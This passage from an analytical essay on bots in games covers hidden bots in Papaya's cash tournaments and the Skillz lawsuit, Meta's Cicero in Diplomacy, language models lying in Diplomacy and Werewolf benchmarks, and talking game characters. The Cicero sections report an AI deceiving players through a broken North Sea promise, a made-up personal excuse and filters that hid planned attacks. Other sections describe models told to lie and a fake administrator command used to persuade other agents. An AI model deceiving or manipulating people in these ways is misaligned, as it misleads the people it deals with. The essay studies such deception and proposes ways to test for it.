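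The experiment also found that two-thirds of the participants who had faced a human guessed afterwards that they had faced an AI, which is a problem for the self-efficacy explanation. Once players know that some opponents are bots, they may doubt their wins over people as well. Yang and colleagues treat this possibility as a competing hypothesis, under which bots would make people play less. The increase in play is evidence against this hypothesis only to the extent that the comparison between the groups can be trusted.

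PUBG Corporation had some reason to expect that labeling the bots would make them less fun. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) combined 25 comparisons from nine studies in which people believed they were playing either a human or a computer. Responses such as enjoyment, arousal and motivation were on average 0.63 standard deviations stronger when people thought their opponent was human. For motivation alone, the difference was 0.44.

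The effects varied considerably around the average. Two studies led by the same researcher supplied 14 of the 25 comparisons, including all the largest effects. Four comparisons recorded whether people chose to play again, the outcome closest to PUBG's playing time. One showed a clear preference for human opponents, and the other three showed no reliable difference. Sony Interactive Entertainment, which has an obvious interest in the subject, funded the work. None of the comparisons placed unmarked bots among many human players, so they don't measure how much of the enjoyment remains after a general announcement that bots are present.

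### Help for beginners or engineered self-belief

The bots can easily be seen as help for beginners, who were dying in PUBG before they could learn anything. Weaker opponents gave them time to practise. PUBG Corporation said it was adding bots and explained why, kept them out of Ranked, and let players check the records. Unlike in the cash tournaments run by the games company Papaya, no money depended on the results.

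If the researchers are right that the bots work because players misjudge whom they have beaten, the operator gains playing time from a false belief that it could correct by labeling the bots. That comes close to manipulation, since players would be playing more because they overestimate their own ability. George Mason University's article describes the solution as letting AI play alongside humans "as long as the humans are none the wiser". Announcing that the game has bots weakens this criticism but doesn't remove it, because players can know that bots exist and still overestimate how many of the opponents they beat were human.

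Both explanations predict longer play, so observing it doesn't show which is right. It is also unclear whether longer play benefits players, and the study did not measure whether they were happier. Operators have their own reasons to value it. *EOMM* (2017), a matchmaking framework tested with data from the games company Electronic Arts, chooses opponents to minimise the risk that players quit, even when that makes games less evenly matched.

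Bots may keep beginners playing because they make matches easier or because they lead beginners to overestimate their own skill. The evidence so far favors the first explanation, but neither has had a fair test. PUBG's operator could test both by randomly assigning beginners to face the same bots with or without labels identifying them during play. Before some matches against people only, it could ask both groups how well they expect to do. If the bots mainly provide practice, both groups should improve against people and keep playing. If the effect depends on beginners overestimating their skill, the labels should remove most of the extra play, and the group without labels should expect to do better than it does. The operator could then show that group how many of its wins were against bots and ask whether they would have wanted to know at the time.

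## Hidden bots in Papaya's cash tournaments

Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company, runs phone games such as Solitaire Cash and Bingo Cash, in which people pay to enter tournaments for cash prizes. From 2019 until late 2023, many of their opponents were bots. Papaya told customers that it used none, whereas PUBG's operator had announced its bots. Skillz, a competitor whose parent company is now called Firy, sued Papaya in 2024. The case produced an unusually detailed record of an operator using bots to decide who won.

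### Why a new platform lacks opponents

In a real-money skill game, the players in a tournament get the same deck or layout and play separately, and the platform compares their scores. It keeps part of the entry fees and pays out the rest as prizes, so unlike a casino, it is supposed to earn the same amount whoever wins.

Such a platform needs *liquidity*, meaning enough customers to match people of similar skill without a long wait. Skillz, which opened the first of these platforms in 2012, mostly offered matches between two people. Papaya entered the market in 2019 with tournaments of up to 20 places, which are much harder to fill. Someone who finishes a game in the middle of the night might wait hours for 19 other people to play. A new platform with long waits has trouble keeping customers, and losing them makes the waits longer.

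### Filler bots and tailored bots

Papaya used two kinds of bot, which federal judge Denise Cote describes from the company's own documents in *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd et al* (2025). *Liquidity bots* filled empty places so that tournaments could close quickly and players could put their winnings into new ones. A tournament with 20 participants could consist of one person and 19 bots, according to *Skillz v. Papaya*, a law firm's account of the judgment on dwo.co.il. *Tailored bots* fixed where a particular player finished. To guarantee the result, Papaya filled every other place in those tournaments with bots.

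Neither kind of bot played the games. The judgment of July 2026, as quoted by Tushnet (2026) in *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*, describes them as "essentially scores designated by Papaya's algorithms" and not as artificially intelligent players. Papaya attached each score to a username and a profile that looked like a customer's. These bots took players' places, but they were less sophisticated than a scripted fishing bot in World of Warcraft and were not agents, since they did not observe or choose anything.

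In an invented example, a five-player tournament costs $5 to enter and pays $15 for first place and $7 for second. Ana has lost six times in a row, and Ben has won six times in a row. The operator enters each of them in a separate tournament against four bots and sets the bots' scores after the person has finished, which lets it control the result.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 6,200 | 9,400 |
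| Bots' scores | 5,900, 5,500, 5,100, 4,600 | 9,900, 9,700, 9,500, 8,800 |
| Person's place | First | Fourth |
| Prize paid | $15 | $0 |
| Operator's gain or loss | −$10 | +$5 |

Ben played far better than Ana and won nothing. Scoring 9,800 would not have helped him, because the operator would have given the bots higher scores. Ana's win cost the operator $10, which the operator may recover if she keeps paying to enter.

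The example also shows why bots give the operator a stake in the result. With five people, it collects $25, pays out $22 and keeps $3, whoever wins. With one person and four bots, it collects $5 and pays out $15, $7 or nothing, depending on where the person finishes. If a lone player finishes in each of the five places equally often, the average prize is $4.40 and the operator keeps 60 cents, the same as its share per person in the all-human tournament. It earns more than that if it lets the player win less often. Papaya argued that it made less money in sessions with bots, because bots don't pay to enter. That can be true of each tournament and still mislead, because the operator can make as much or more from each person who pays.

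### The record for 2021 to 2024

Papaya hosted 2.6 billion tournaments in these years and used tailored bots in over 630 million of them, about a quarter. It stopped using bots near the end of 2023, so the share must have been higher while it was using them. More than 7.3 million people played in at least one tournament that Papaya designed for them to win, and over half of all its players played in at least one designed for them to lose. Bots of either kind appeared in about 90% of cash tournaments in early 2021 and in roughly half just before Papaya stopped using them.

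About 13 million of the platform's participants were bots and about 11 million were people. The bot count must refer to separate profiles, so it understates how often people met bots. Even if each tailored tournament had included only one bot, each bot profile would have had to appear almost 50 times on average.

Papaya advertised $6.7 billion in prizes and paid customers roughly $2 billion. Bots "won" the other $4.7 billion. GamesBeat's *Skillz (now Firy) wins $719M judgment against Papaya Gaming* describes a similar figure that Skillz gave in court, $4.5 billion, as money "stolen from tournaments". But these figures don't measure how much players lost, because bots paid no fees towards the prizes and most of that money probably never existed. In Ben's tournament, the operator advertises $22 and pays none of it, but Ben loses only $5. Papaya's experts argued that people received more prize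 money in total because of the bots, which could be true if the bots led them to enter many more tournaments.

According to the judgment, Papaya gave wins to players on a losing streak to motivate them to enter more tournaments. This was clearly manipulation, because it worked by misleading players about how they had done, and each further entry cost them money. It is less clear how effective the practice was, because the trial figures count tournaments and do not compare players who were given wins with similar players who weren't.

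### More than 200 denials

Papaya's advertising called the games "fair" and "skill-based" and said the company had "no vested interest" in who won. Many customers were suspicious anyway. Between 2021 and 2023, Papaya responded to complaints more than 200 times with the assurance that "we do not use bots". When one customer asked whether every opponent was a real player, Papaya effectively said yes and added that controlling tournaments manually would not be fair to other players.

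Papaya's support staff had instructions to refer any complaint that mentioned "bot" or "AI" to management. The company removed posts about bots from its Facebook group and closed the accounts of two players who had voiced suspicions. A co-founder wrote that one of them "smells like trouble". Deleting the posts made it harder for players to warn each other, as regulars in the text worlds of the 1990s had warned newcomers about the bot Julia. Papaya's players also had less evidence for judging whether an opponent was a bot, since they could see little except a profile and a score.

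Executives recognised that customers were noticing the bots and that this damaged trust in the games' fairness. They responded by making the profiles look more human. An employee also wrote that the bots' winning margins "should be smaller and less obvious to our players".

Papaya's corporate witness called the denials "an unfortunate mistake" and blamed them on the outside firm that handled customer support. The executives declined to testify before trial, citing their right not to incriminate themselves. After the trial, Cote concluded that staff had denied there were bots at the executives' direction.

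### Would players have quit?

Skillz had to show that the false statements mattered to customers. Its expert, the economist Andreas Groehn, surveyed 500 people about what they would do if they learned that some of their supposedly human opponents were bots. He asked half of them whether they would continue playing and the other half whether they would stop. As a control, he asked the same people how they would react to waiting an hour for a game's result.

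| Question and answer | Opponents were bots | An hour's wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue? Unlikely or very unlikely | 51.2% | 40.8% | 10.4 points |
| Stop? Likely or very likely | 66.8% | 54.8% | 12.0 points |

Changing "continue" to "stop" in the question moved the answers by 14 to 16 points, more than changing the bad news from a wait to bots did, so much of the raw response reflects how people answer such questions. dwo.co.il cites only the 66.8%, the highest of the four numbers. In *claims about game provider's bot use*, Tushnet, a law professor, doubted that surveys like this support more than qualitative conclusions.

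The differences of 10.4 and 12.0 points are better evidence. With about 250 people per wording, chance could account for roughly nine points, or probably somewhat less because the same people answered both questions. So bots seem to have put off more people than the wait did. But an hour's wait is also a drawback, and subtracting it removes some people who would object to both. The difference therefore measures how much worse bots are than waiting. This comparison is useful because a new platform without bots would have had to make its customers wait.

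The survey can't show how many customers Papaya would have lost, because people often keep playing games they say they would quit. Papaya also objected that the question measured anger at being deceived. This seems right, because the question described opponents that respondents had believed were human. People who had known about the bots from the start might have reacted less strongly, or never joined.

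A second survey asked 400 people who had played such games what Papaya's marketing led them to believe. After watching a video advertisement, 45.8% thought all the players were human, and 60% did after reading a description assembled from Papaya's statements. This survey had no control, and Cote didn't think it needed one. Tushnet disagreed and suggested showing other people a description that didn't mention the opponents. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 60% would have assumed human opponents anyway.

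A few players asked Papaya to close their accounts because they suspected bots. Papaya's damages expert testified that the number of tournaments fell by only 20% after the company turned the bots off. But by then Papaya had millions of customers to match with one another, and it had not told them what had changed.

### From the verdict to the judgment

The Lanham Act, a US federal law, lets a company sue a competitor over false advertising that matters to customers and harms the company's business. Papaya argued that it had never advertised its games as free of bots and that the Act imposes no general duty to disclose them. Cote replied that the advertising should be judged by how a reasonable customer would understand it. A jury could find that words such as "players", "individuals" and "skill-based", taken together, promised human opponents.

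Papaya's expert concluded that skill still mattered more than chance in its tournaments. That may well be true on average, since about three-quarters of them had no tailored bots, but it doesn't show that skill mattered more in the rest. The company also said that bots were so common in the industry that customers expected them. This is hard to reconcile with the effort it put into denying that it used them.

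Papaya's most serious argument was that if the bots had harmed Skillz and the advertising had not, the right comparison was with a Papaya that used the same bots and described them truthfully. Cote held that no such company could have existed, because app stores and payment processors accepted Papaya on the basis of certificates that said its games were not gambling and didn't mention bots. Her reasoning is most obviously right for tailored bots, but it also applies to the others. An operator that set a filler bot's score honestly in advance would still keep the prize whenever the bot won.

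On 23 April 2026, the jury found for Skillz and awarded $420 million in damages, about two-thirds of what Skillz's expert had estimated. It also gave the judge two advisory figures, $719 million for Papaya's unjust profits and $652 million for what Papaya had saved on attracting customers. On 27 July, Judge Cote ordered Papaya to pay the $719 million instead of the $420 million, plus about $10.1 million in legal fees. She declined to double the $719 million or triple the $420 million.

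The $719 million depends on a rough calculation. Skillz's other expert, Jim Bergman, compared the two companies at what he considered similar stages of growth and found that Skillz had spent 2.10 times as much as Papaya to acquire each paying user. He attributed the whole difference to bots and divided Papaya's annual revenue growth by 2.10 to estimate its growth without them. If revenue had doubled in a year, for example, he would estimate that it would have grown by 48% without bots. Papaya objected that a better interface, social media strategy or loyalty programme could also have made its customers cheaper to attract. Cote left that objection to the jury, which may have had it in mind when it reduced the damages but endorsed the profits figure in full.

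The jury ruled on false advertising, not on whether the tournaments were gambling. *Skillz v. Papaya Gaming*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, therefore overstates the verdict when it describes the theory that hidden bots turn a skill game into illegal gambling as "now credited by a jury". The firm is probably right that players' lawyers will use the theory. Players have a reason to sue because the $719 million goes to Skillz rather than to the people who paid to compete against invented scores.

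### No ban on bots

Skillz also asked for an order forbidding Papaya to use bots. Cote refused on 29 July because the case concerned false advertising, not bots as such. She also refused to make Papaya spend six months showing every user a notice about its past use of bots. The false advertising had ended more than two years earlier, which she called "probably an infinity in the online gaming world", and nobody had shown how many current players had seen the advertising. Players who never followed the case may therefore still not know that some of their results were fixed.

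Operators can still fill empty places if they describe truthfully what they do. Another operator, Pulse Games, tells players on its help page *Am I playing against bots* that they face a recorded game by a real person of similar skill when no suitable live opponent is available. This ensures that a person achieved the opposing score, but it does not by itself make the contest fair, since an operator with a large library could pick a recording that it knows will win or lose. For the contest to be fair, the operator would have to choose the recording before the player's game begins and have no stake in the result.

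Papaya counterclaimed that its rival Skillz had made false statements in its advertising about how it matched players and kept bots off its platform. Bloomberg Law's *Skillz Defeats Papaya's Counterclaims in Row Over Bots in Games* (2025) reports that these claims failed because Papaya had not shown that the statements injured it, which does not establish that the statements were true.

### The appeal and the unpaid debt

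Papaya said in July that it was preparing an appeal, according to CTech's *Papaya ordered to pay $719 million in Skillz dispute*. O'Connor (2026), in *Papaya Files Concedes It Can't Pay $719M Judgment*, described the company as already appealing on 3 August, but the Israeli newspaper Globes wrote on 26 August that it still intended to appeal (Silon, 2026, *The court approved*, in Hebrew). Papaya expects the appeal to take up to several years.

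Meanwhile, Papaya has sought protection from Skillz in an Israeli insolvency case and a related one in Delaware. Mobilegamer.biz's *US court blocks Papaya from moving money out of the US* (2026) reports that the Delaware judge restricted payments from Papaya's US accounts in October. She found that the company had moved more than $70 million to Israel before the trial without telling the New York court, which was then considering whether to freeze its assets. In mid-November, a Tel Aviv court considered a new repayment plan, which Skillz opposed. Shafir's *A hen that lays golden eggs* (2026), also in Globes and in Hebrew, reports that the Tel Aviv judge put great weight on keeping the company in business and told Skillz to propose a concrete alternative.

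### What AviaGames did and did not lose

Skillz had earlier sued another competitor, AviaGames, for patent infringement. A jury found that AviaGames had wilfully infringed one patent and awarded Skillz $42.9 million, as GamesBeat's *Jury awards Skillz $42.9M in patent infringement trial* reports. AviaGames later settled for $80 million.

The claims about bots in the AviaGames case are still allegations. Skillz said that AviaGames matched paying customers with bots, including a "shark robot" for people who won too much, and that staff called the bots "cucumbers" and "guides". Players then sued as well. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) names more than ten types of bot, including a "NOOB_ROBOT" and a "COMFORT_ROBOT", and alleges that the company adjusted how often its bots won as its need for money changed. The complaint quotes internal messages and trial testimony, so it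 rests on more than players' suspicions, but the players' lawyers chose the quotations. AviaGames' chief executive, Vickie Chen, testified that the company did not use bots in multiplayer games where people had wagered money. The patent verdict did not resolve this dispute. Papaya, by contrast, did not dispute in court that it had used bots.

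## Cicero and later language agents in games of negotiation and deception

Cicero, an agent Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, had to negotiate with its opponents in ordinary English, whereas the bots in Papaya's tournaments never communicated with the people they beat. In 2022 it sent 5,277 messages in an online league whose players did not know it was software. Meta described Cicero as largely honest, but researchers who reviewed its games called it "an expert liar".

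### Alliances and betrayal in Diplomacy

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe before the First World War. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. On each turn the players talk privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously, and no agreement they make is binding.

The combat rules force players to cooperate. If one French army attacks a region that one German army holds, the forces are equal and nothing happens. If a neighbouring English fleet supports the attack, two beat one and France takes the region. France therefore needs England's help and may move its armies away from the English border to keep England friendly, which makes France an easy target for England.

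In the league that Cicero entered, games ended after the game year 1908, and each player's score was proportional to the square of their centre count. Suppose the seven players hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres. The leader scores 100/238, or 42%, and the runner-up 27%. If they are allies and the leader takes two centres from the runner-up on the last turn, the leader's score rises to 57% and the runner-up's falls to 14%. Betrayal earlier in the game is riskier because the victim can retaliate and warn others. Meta's team wrote that the best players lie "very infrequently" for this reason.

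### How Cicero planned and wrote

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) describes a system with two main parts. A planner chose moves, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote messages to fit them. Both learned from games on webDiplomacy.net, 40,408 of which included the players' conversations.

Cicero began by predicting what everyone else would do. In simplified notation, it estimated the probability that a player would choose move $a$ as

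$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is how likely a typical human would be to make the move after the same conversation, $Q(a)$ is how much the move would benefit the player, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose England has promised to withdraw a fleet, people who make such promises keep them 90% of the time, and attacking would be worth 0.1 more to England than withdrawing. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack is 23%, and with $\lambda$ at 0.02 it is 94%. Cicero had no separate lie detector for incoming messages, so it relied on this calculation to guard against false promises.

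The planner then picked the move with the highest sum of expected value for Cicero and a small bonus for fitting its conversations. It used a smaller $\lambda$ for this choice than for its predictions, so Cicero followed its own conversations less closely than it predicted other players would follow theirs.

Cicero then used a language model to write its messages. The model received the conversation, the state of the board and an *intent*, which paired the move Cicero currently planned to make with whichever of the recipient's plausible moves would help Cicero most. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, for example, the model might write to Italy, "Could you support me into BUL in return?" Cicero recalculated its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its own move from the latest one.

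To teach the language model this link, Meta had to label millions of old messages with the moves they implied. Some human players had lied, so their messages did not match their moves. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained the labelling model without the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, judged by how likely they were to draw complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes this as excluding deceptive training data, which is true only of the labelling model. The model that wrote Cicero's messages was also trained on the liars' messages, and was supposed to be honest because it was given Cicero's real plan.

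Finally, Cicero filtered out bad messages. One group of classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter looked for messages that contradicted Cicero's plan and caught 65% of them. A third estimated how each message would change the other players' moves and dropped those that would hurt Cicero, such as a warning to the player it was about to attack. Cicero could therefore conceal an attack, though it was designed not to lie about one.

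Some messages that contradicted the plan must have passed the filter. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of the model's unfiltered messages consistent with the plan. If the filter caught 65% of the rest, it would have missed two or three of every hundred messages the model wrote.

### Forty anonymous games

Cicero played 40 league games on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and a game took about two hours. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

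The website's operators told users that the site took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players. Meta did not tell the league's players that Cicero was in their games, but the site's operators knew, since Cicero played through a connection that removed personal details from people's messages. After the research ended, Meta told everyone who had played against Cicero and asked permission to publish their conversations.

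Bakhtin and colleagues said they hid the fact that Cicero was a bot because they wanted to see whether it could pass as human and expected people to treat a known bot differently. In earlier games without conversation, some players had tried to find the bot so they could attack it. These are sound reasons for an experiment, but the players still spent hours building trust with a program without having agreed to do so. Unlike Papaya's customers, the players had no money at stake and learned the truth within months.

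No message during the games indicated that anyone thought Cicero was software. One player suspected one of its accounts in a post-game chat, but the suspicion did not spread. This is fairly good evidence that Cicero passed as human, though players might have kept their doubts to themselves. The rapid pace probably helped, because people in a hurry also contradict themselves.

### The promise to England

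Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) read the published games and disagreed in *AI Deception*. Park and O'Gara (2023) quote the messages from their main example in a summary of the same work. Cicero, playing France, proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea, which England held, and Germany agreed to invade. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea". When England accepted, Cicero wrote to Germany, "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

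Members of Meta's team had already defended Cicero against such charges in a Reddit discussion in December 2022. Posting as MetaAI_Official, they said that Cicero sometimes changed its mind but "does not intentionally lie". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, added that it had "lied" only by accident and that one could see it meant its messages when it sent them.

Park and colleagues reject this explanation for the North Sea, because Cicero approached England only after arranging the attack with Germany. That order of events makes a sincere promise look unlikely, but it doesn't rule one out, because Cicero recalculated its plan after every message. The plan it held when it wrote to England would show whether the promise was sincere, but neither Park and colleagues nor Goff quoted it. Without that record, I would not follow Park and colleagues in calling the deception "premeditated".

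Even if the promise was sincere, Cicero deceived England. By the time it wrote the last message to Germany, its plan relied on England's mistaken belief, which it did nothing to correct. The filter against harmful messages would probably have blocked a correction. *we need to talk about cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly concludes that a series of honest messages can add up to a betrayal if the plan may change after each one.

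Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than truth, whether or not the system has intentions. Meta's defence was that Cicero did not lie intentionally. Both descriptions can fit the same messages, but the first matters more to England's player, who loses the North Sea whether or not Cicero intended to deceive.

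In another example, Cicero went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The intents covered only moves on the board, so they could not prevent Cicero from lying about itself. Diplomacy players accept lies about armies, but that acceptance does not extend to this kind of lie.

These examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. Park and colleagues selected them from thousands of messages and did not compare Cicero with the human players in the same games.

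### Comparing Cicero with people

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other places. This time the players knew they would face a bot, but not which opponents it controlled. They entered their planned moves before each negotiation, and they marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they suspected were lies. The researchers also logged Cicero's plans.

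A program then extracted promises and suggestions from the messages and compared them with the moves. It counted a *broken commitment* when a player agreed to a move and did not make it, whatever the reason, so this measure avoids the argument about Cicero's intentions. It counted *persuasion* when a player made a suggested move that they had not already planned.

| Measure | Human senders | Cicero |
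|---|---|---|
| Messages sent per player per game | 107 | 205 |
| Messages that human recipients suspected were lies | 7.1% | 14.4% |
| Messages to people that broke a commitment | 1.5% | 0.76% |
| Broken commitments per player per game, to anyone | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Success rate when trying to persuade a person | 21.1% | 10.9% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. That is true per message, but Cicero sent almost twice as many messages. By their totals, Cicero and the average human player broke nearly the same number of commitments per game. In a test, only about half of the broken commitments their detector flagged were real, and it could not recognise a false offer of a general alliance.

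People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but their suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies. People also lied more to Cicero, with deliberate lies making up about 5.3% of the messages they sent to it, compared with 2.0% of those they sent to each other.

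This distrust may partly explain Cicero's weak persuasion. Players who know that a bot is present can discount advice from anyone who seems like one, which the league's players in 2022 had no reason to do. It is less clear how well players who knew about the bot could identify it. By the end of a game, their guesses had an F-score of 0.81, which combines the share of guesses that were right with the share of Cicero's copies they found. If the researchers calculated it in the usual way, a player who called all six opponents Cicero would score 0.80 in a game with three people. However, returning players did better than newcomers, so the guesses probably reflected some skill.

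Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the places, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Most of its advantage seems to have come from tactics. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres, which was indistinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. This casts doubt on Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game by a wide margin. However, communication may matter more against people, which the games between copies did not test.

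### Language models in Diplomacy and Werewolf

Cicero needed special training and a purpose-built planner. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation. The harness describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and keeps a private diary for each player. In the paper's benchmark, the tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. Testing one model cost between $15 and $250.

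The two best models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2, scored about the same when they could negotiate, but o3 was clearly ahead when they could not. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours had made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, loyalty to allies can lower a model's score in Diplomacy.

The same researchers also tested persuasion directly by setting up a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, then telling the model playing Turkey to win them over by a particular method. Lying and sincere apology worked much better than reason or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake administrator's command succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and shifted the other players' attitudes more than twice as far. But the researchers had ordered the model to lie, and all its targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small,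 so the experiment measures how well models lie on request to a gullible listener.

Instructions also strongly affected ordinary play. When prompts urged attack, the share of Mistral-Small's orders telling units to stay put fell from 58.9% to 24.1%, and Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten instead of three. A count of betrayals in such games would therefore depend heavily on what the prompt encouraged.

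In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and must deceive the rest. They kill the other players one by one, while everyone debates whom to vote out. Park and O'Gara describe an early experiment with a similar game, in which GPT-4, playing the killer, invented an alibi and accused the witness of shifting the blame. GPT-4 regularly beat the older GPT-3.

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, later introduced larger public comparisons through Game Arena, where AI models play one another. The launch featured chess, and Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explained that every model would play every other more than a hundred times. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced the addition of Werewolf and poker on 2 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic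 board games*, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking at the time. Newer models have since replaced them.

Playing more matches makes a ranking more reliable, but the ranking still doesn't measure honesty. A good Werewolf player has to lie well as a werewolf and spot lies as a villager, and a single score combines both skills. These games also have no human players, so they can't show whether people would believe the same lies.

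### What a permitted lie is evidence of

Zhang and colleagues distinguish what models can do from what agents actually do. Lies in Werewolf are mainly evidence of what models can do, because an honest model that understood the rules would also lie in the game.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model lies whenever lying helps it, and an 80% chance that it lies only where the rules allow. The first kind of model might lie in 95% of Werewolf games and the second in 90%. Seeing the model lie in one game would then raise the 20% to 21%. In a task where lying is forbidden but would help the model, the first kind might lie 50% of the time and the second 5%. Seeing one lie there would raise the 20% to 71%. These numbers are invented, but a lie in the game changes the estimate only slightly as long as both kinds of model lie often in it.

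Cicero's case is more informative than Werewolf in one respect, because its developers had tried to prevent it from lying even though the rules of Diplomacy allowed it. Its behaviour therefore shows that a safeguard can work on each message and fail over a whole conversation, which could happen just as easily in a sales negotiation. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* argues that Cicero itself would be hard to move out of Diplomacy, but that its method of writing messages from a plan and withholding those that reveal hostile intentions would suit any written negotiation. Neither point shows that Cicero had a general disposition to deceive.

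*AI Deception* (2025), a survey separate from Park and colleagues' similarly titled paper, argues that deception arises from capability, incentive and an external trigger, and that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive "inevitably" deceive when triggered. Games can't test that claim well, because they give systems permission to deceive along with the incentive.

### A test for a tendency to lie

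A better test would separate the two by giving an agent the same bargaining problem under different rules. One version would allow bluffing, and another would require every statement about the agent's own plans to be true. A third would present the problem as ordinary work, such as agreeing on delivery dates with a supplier for a user who has asked for honest dealing. Each version would need a matching version in which a false statement gains the agent nothing.

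The twin is there to separate lies from mistakes. A simple measure of the tendency is

$$T = P(\text{false} \mid \text{forbidden, profitable}) - P(\text{false} \mid \text{forbidden, unprofitable})$$

If an agent makes false statements in 6% of conversations when they would benefit it and 4% when they wouldn't, only the difference of two percentage points is evidence that it lies for gain. Researchers should also record the agent's plan before each message, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did, and check whether it tells the other side when the plan changes. Otherwise they would end up in the same argument as Meta and its critics over whether a broken promise was a lie or a change of plan.

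The agent should not be able to tell that it is being tested, and the result should hold under several differently worded prompts. The test would also have to include many conversations, because an agent that told no lies in 300 independent conversations could still lie in up to about 1% of future ones. At that rate, an agent that negotiates with thousands of people would deceive dozens.

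## Talking AI characters in commercial games

Players of Fortnite and PUBG knew that the games' talking characters were AI because the operators advertised them that way, whereas Cicero's opponents did not know they were negotiating with software. Fortnite's Darth Vader repeated swear words within hours of the character's release in May 2025. PUBG's AI teammate, which players could try for two weeks in June 2026, had more ordinary problems, such as overlooking enemies in plain view.

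### How a remark becomes an action

Like the LLM agents that beat Minecraft, a talking character needs a harness that describes the game to its language model and carries out the model's decisions. It also needs one program to convert the player's speech into text and another to convert its own lines into speech.

Much of the character's personality usually comes from a *character prompt*, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. In *LeagueBot*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2026) wrote one for a voice assistant that helps beginners play League of Legends. They followed a template from the voice company ElevenLabs with six elements: personality, environment, tone, goal, guardrails and tools. Guardrails are instructions about what to avoid, and tools are functions the model can call, such as looking something up. A prompt makes some replies more likely but doesn't guarantee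 them, because the model also receives the player's words as text, and these can lead it away from the prompt's instructions.

Ordinary code can set firmer limits on what a character does, since the model can only request actions that the game offers. *F.A.C.U.L* (2025) describes an AI teammate for a shooting game. The teammate breaks each spoken command into parts, such as an action and an object, and uses a confidence score to divide the work between a small, fast model and a larger one.

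PUBG Ally, the system behind PUBG's AI teammate, has all of these parts. Two of its developers at KRAFTON, the company that runs PUBG, explained how it works in an interview with NVIDIA, which supplied some of the models. They mentioned a tester who asked the teammate to look out for a Beryl, a rifle. The table shows how that request moves through the system. The developers described the steps and the outcome, but the item list and the reply are invented.

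| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The player holds down a key, says "Look out for a Beryl" and releases it. A speech model converts this to text. |
| Prompt | The language model receives the text together with its standing instructions, which tell it to rely only on fresh data about the match. |
| Game state | The model calls a tool that lists nearby items and gets back a sentence such as "There is an M416 and a bandage nearby." |
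| Decision | The model writes a reply, "No Beryl here, I'll keep looking," and chooses an action from those available. |
| Action | Conventional game code moves the character and handles any fighting on the way. |
| Voice | A text-to-speech model speaks the reply. |
| Memory | The system records the Beryl in the player's profile. In the next match, the teammate looks for one without being asked. |

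The conventional code in the action step is a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of rules that the game checks many times a second. It handles movement, aiming and immediate reactions, so the character can shoot back without waiting for the language model. KRAFTON's developers said that deciding what to leave to the tree and what to send to the model took much of their engineering effort.

The developers also tried larger models on remote servers, but the replies often came too late for a firefight. They settled on a model with 2 billion parameters and compressed it to run on the player's graphics card alongside the game. A model this small contains little information about PUBG, so they trained it on good answers from a larger one. For the Korean version, KRAFTON used A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, according to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands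 of Matches*.

The instruction to rely on fresh data is meant to stop the model from inventing facts. For example, before it tells the player how much ammunition it has, it is supposed to use a tool to read the number from the game. Memory from earlier matches is riskier, because the game can change after the system stores something. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a research survey, warns that saving a transcript is not enough if what a character remembers no longer matches the current game.

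Filters can check the player's words before they reach the model, or the character's reply before anyone hears it. Checking the reply is harder to do well in a live game because it adds to a delay that players already notice. KRAFTON says that Ally has real-time safeguards but doesn't say which words or topics they block.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

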